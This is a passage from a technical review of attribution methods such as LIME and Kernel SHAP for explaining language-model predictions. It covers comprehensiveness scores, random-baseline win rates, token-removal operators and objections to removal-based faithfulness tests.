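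Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness was about 0.09 on both kinds of review and about 0.20 on both DBPedia and the complaints. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients show almost the same increase from IMDB to DBPedia, so the cause may be the texts rather than the change from sentiment to topic classification. If DBPedia entries have fewer sentences, removing one takes away a larger share of the evidence. The study has no random scores for each dataset, which would show how much of the difference remains, and doesn't state how many texts it explained.

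Llama-3.2-3B's answers on IMDB may hardly have depended on the review. Comprehensiveness was between −0.008 and +0.002 for all five methods, so removing the supposedly important sentences had almost no effect. The other three models were instruction-tuned, but this one seems to have been the base version, and it may have given one letter a high probability whatever the review said.

### LIME on question answering and generated text

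Language models can also explain their answers in words. Admoni and colleagues tested whether these explanations depend on the same parts of the question as the answers do. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model gave one answer and five explanations. They then used LIME to score the question's tokens separately for the answer and for each explanation, using 500 samples and replacing each removed token with a padding token. The value function was the log-probability of the whole output, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

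If an answer and its explanation depend on the same tokens, their token scores should have similar rankings. With LIME, the average rank correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the model and dataset. With a version of Integrated Gradients applied to an internal layer of the model, it was between 0.39 and 0.46. Part of the gap may be due to LIME's sampling noise, which lowers the correlation between two sets of scores even when the true scores agree.

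The two attribution methods also disagreed about which explanations matched the answer best. On 10,880 questions, they chose the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this agreement moderate, but ranking the five explanations at random would also give 20% and 60% on average.

They then trained the models to prefer explanations whose LIME scores matched those of the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, the average correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206. Such gains mostly did not carry over to other attribution methods, including Kernel SHAP. Admoni and colleagues conclude that each method measures a different kind of importance. They reject the idea that training exploited quirks of LIME, because a second similarity measure improved too. But that measure uses the same LIME scores, so it can't rule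 this out. The study measures agreement between answers and explanations and does not test whether LIME's scores are faithful.

Shilpika and colleagues did test faithfulness, but with only seven prompts. They ran LIME on six generative models with 0.1 to 1.7 billion parameters and measured how well its scores predicted changes in the probability of a fixed reply. They compared LIME with their own score for each prompt token,

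$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{w} P(w \mid p_{-\mu})\, P(r \mid p_{-\mu}, w)},$$

where $r$ is the reply, $p$ is the prompt, $p_{-\mu}$ is the prompt without the token at position $\mu$, and $w$ runs over the vocabulary. This is the idea behind input marginalisation, except that the explained model itself supplies the probabilities of the replacement tokens. It requires a calculation for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

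Shilpika and colleagues report that their score usually beat or came close to LIME and four other methods. Their deletion test replaced tokens instead of deleting them, which resembles how their score works. They tested seven prompts of different kinds, so the results cannot show whether LIME does better on some tasks than on others.

### Why these tests need random baselines

Several of these studies report removal scores without comparing them to random choices, which can be misleading. In a separate experiment with their framework, ICE, Basu and Chakraborty removed reasoning steps instead of tokens and compared raw comprehensiveness with the win rate against random selections. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 on SST-2, but the selected steps beat only 20% of the random selections, because removing almost any steps had a large effect. Across 120 such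 comparisons, the two measures led to different conclusions about comprehensiveness in 44% of cases, and in nearly all of those the raw score was more favourable.

In Basu and Chakraborty's main experiments, which tested only attention and gradient scores, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, English dataset and method had a win rate below 50% with deletion, and 14 of the 18 used gradients. In "gorgeous, witty, seductive", for example, gradients from Llama-3.1-8B ranked the word "a" highest. Nine of the 18 win rates are close enough to 50% that they may not differ from chance, since the reported confidence intervals extend up to 5.5 points in each direction. The other nine, between 29.5% and 44.2%, are clearly worse than random.

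The removal operator has different effects on short and long texts. For attention scores on SST-2, deletion gave a higher win rate than replacement with tokens from other texts for six of the seven models, and the averages were 57% and 53%. On IMDB, deletion gave a lower win rate for four of the seven, and the averages were 69% and 74%. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it more than replacing words, which keeps the review's length. A study that uses only deletion could therefore underestimate faithfulness on long reviews compared with short sentences.

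Padding may be an especially poor way to remove tokens from the input of generative models. On 100 SST-2 texts, GPT-2's attention scores had a win rate of 60% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens but 13% when they replaced them with padding. Admoni and colleagues used padding for LIME. Wei and colleagues, who used it for occlusion, did find it more stable than the alternatives they tried.

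Basu and Chakraborty also ran LIME on BERT-base, and the results suggest that LIME works better on short texts. LIME's top tokens preserved more of the prediction than those of three other methods on SST-2 (0.617) and e-SNLI (0.450). On IMDB, they preserved 0.182, compared with 0.519 for gradients. LIME also came last on BoolQ and MultiRC. Even on SST-2, its tokens were significantly better than random for only 11% of individual texts.

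Tests that use the size of the scores need another correction. Some keep each token with a probability equal to its score. Suppose two methods rank ten words identically, but the first method's scores average 0.7 and the second's average 0.3. The test keeps about seven words for the first and three for the second, so the first gets a better sufficiency score even though its ranking is no better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. It applies this correction to Llama and Mistral models, but does not compare LIME or Kernel SHAP.

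### Are removal tests reliable for these models?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that they are not. Their opinion paper is about explanations that language models write themselves, but its objections apply to anything that alters the input, including LIME and Kernel SHAP themselves. The paper gives four main reasons:

- The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.
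- Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can change the answer.
- A model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training. For example, it may still predict a sentiment after all the sentiment words have gone.
- Damaged text may cause a refusal, while fluent replacement text may contain patterns that the model exploits.

Using the label probabilities, when they are available, mostly avoids the first problem, because they vary much less between runs than sampled answers do. Shilpika and colleagues note that graphics processors still produce small rounding differences between runs. These differences matter only for words with scores close to zero.

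A random baseline helps with the second problem. If removing almost any word can change the answer, removing random words will change it as often as removing the selected ones, and the win rate will stay near 50%. The baseline doesn't solve the problem of how to word the instruction. When Basu and Chakraborty tried five instructions for SST-2 on GPT-2, the win rate for attention scores ranged from 43% to 73%. A result for one instruction may therefore not hold for another, so evaluators need to test several.

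The possibility that a model answers from memory is a weaker objection. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that if the prediction stays the same without the words an explanation marks as decisive, the test may have correctly found an unfaithful explanation. The prediction may also stay the same because other words carry the same evidence. Running the model on the instruction with an empty text helps separate the two cases. If the model gives the same label with the same confidence, it didn't need the text. Exact Shapley values would then add up to zero, which correctly describes the text's overall effect, although individual words could still have positive and negative scores that cancel out.

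The log-odds between labels remove the part of a refusal's effect that lowers all the labels equally, but they don't help if damaged text also changes which label the model assigns the highest probability. Comparing deletion with replacement can reveal such cases but cannot show which result is right. The objections are therefore good reasons to distrust a test with one prompt, one operator and no baseline, but they don't show that a test with several prompts, operators and baselines is useless.

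Evidence on Kernel SHAP is still missing for the most capable models. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh and Wei and colleagues used models of 2 to 8 billion parameters released by early 2025. In 2026, Tropeano and colleagues studied models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Delaunay studied models of up to 9 billion. None of these four studies tests Kernel SHAP on a frontier model from 2026. If such a model's interface returns only text, estimating one label's probability with a standard error of one percentage point can take 2,500 runs. Explaining a single prediction with 1,000 coalitions would then take 2.5 million runs.
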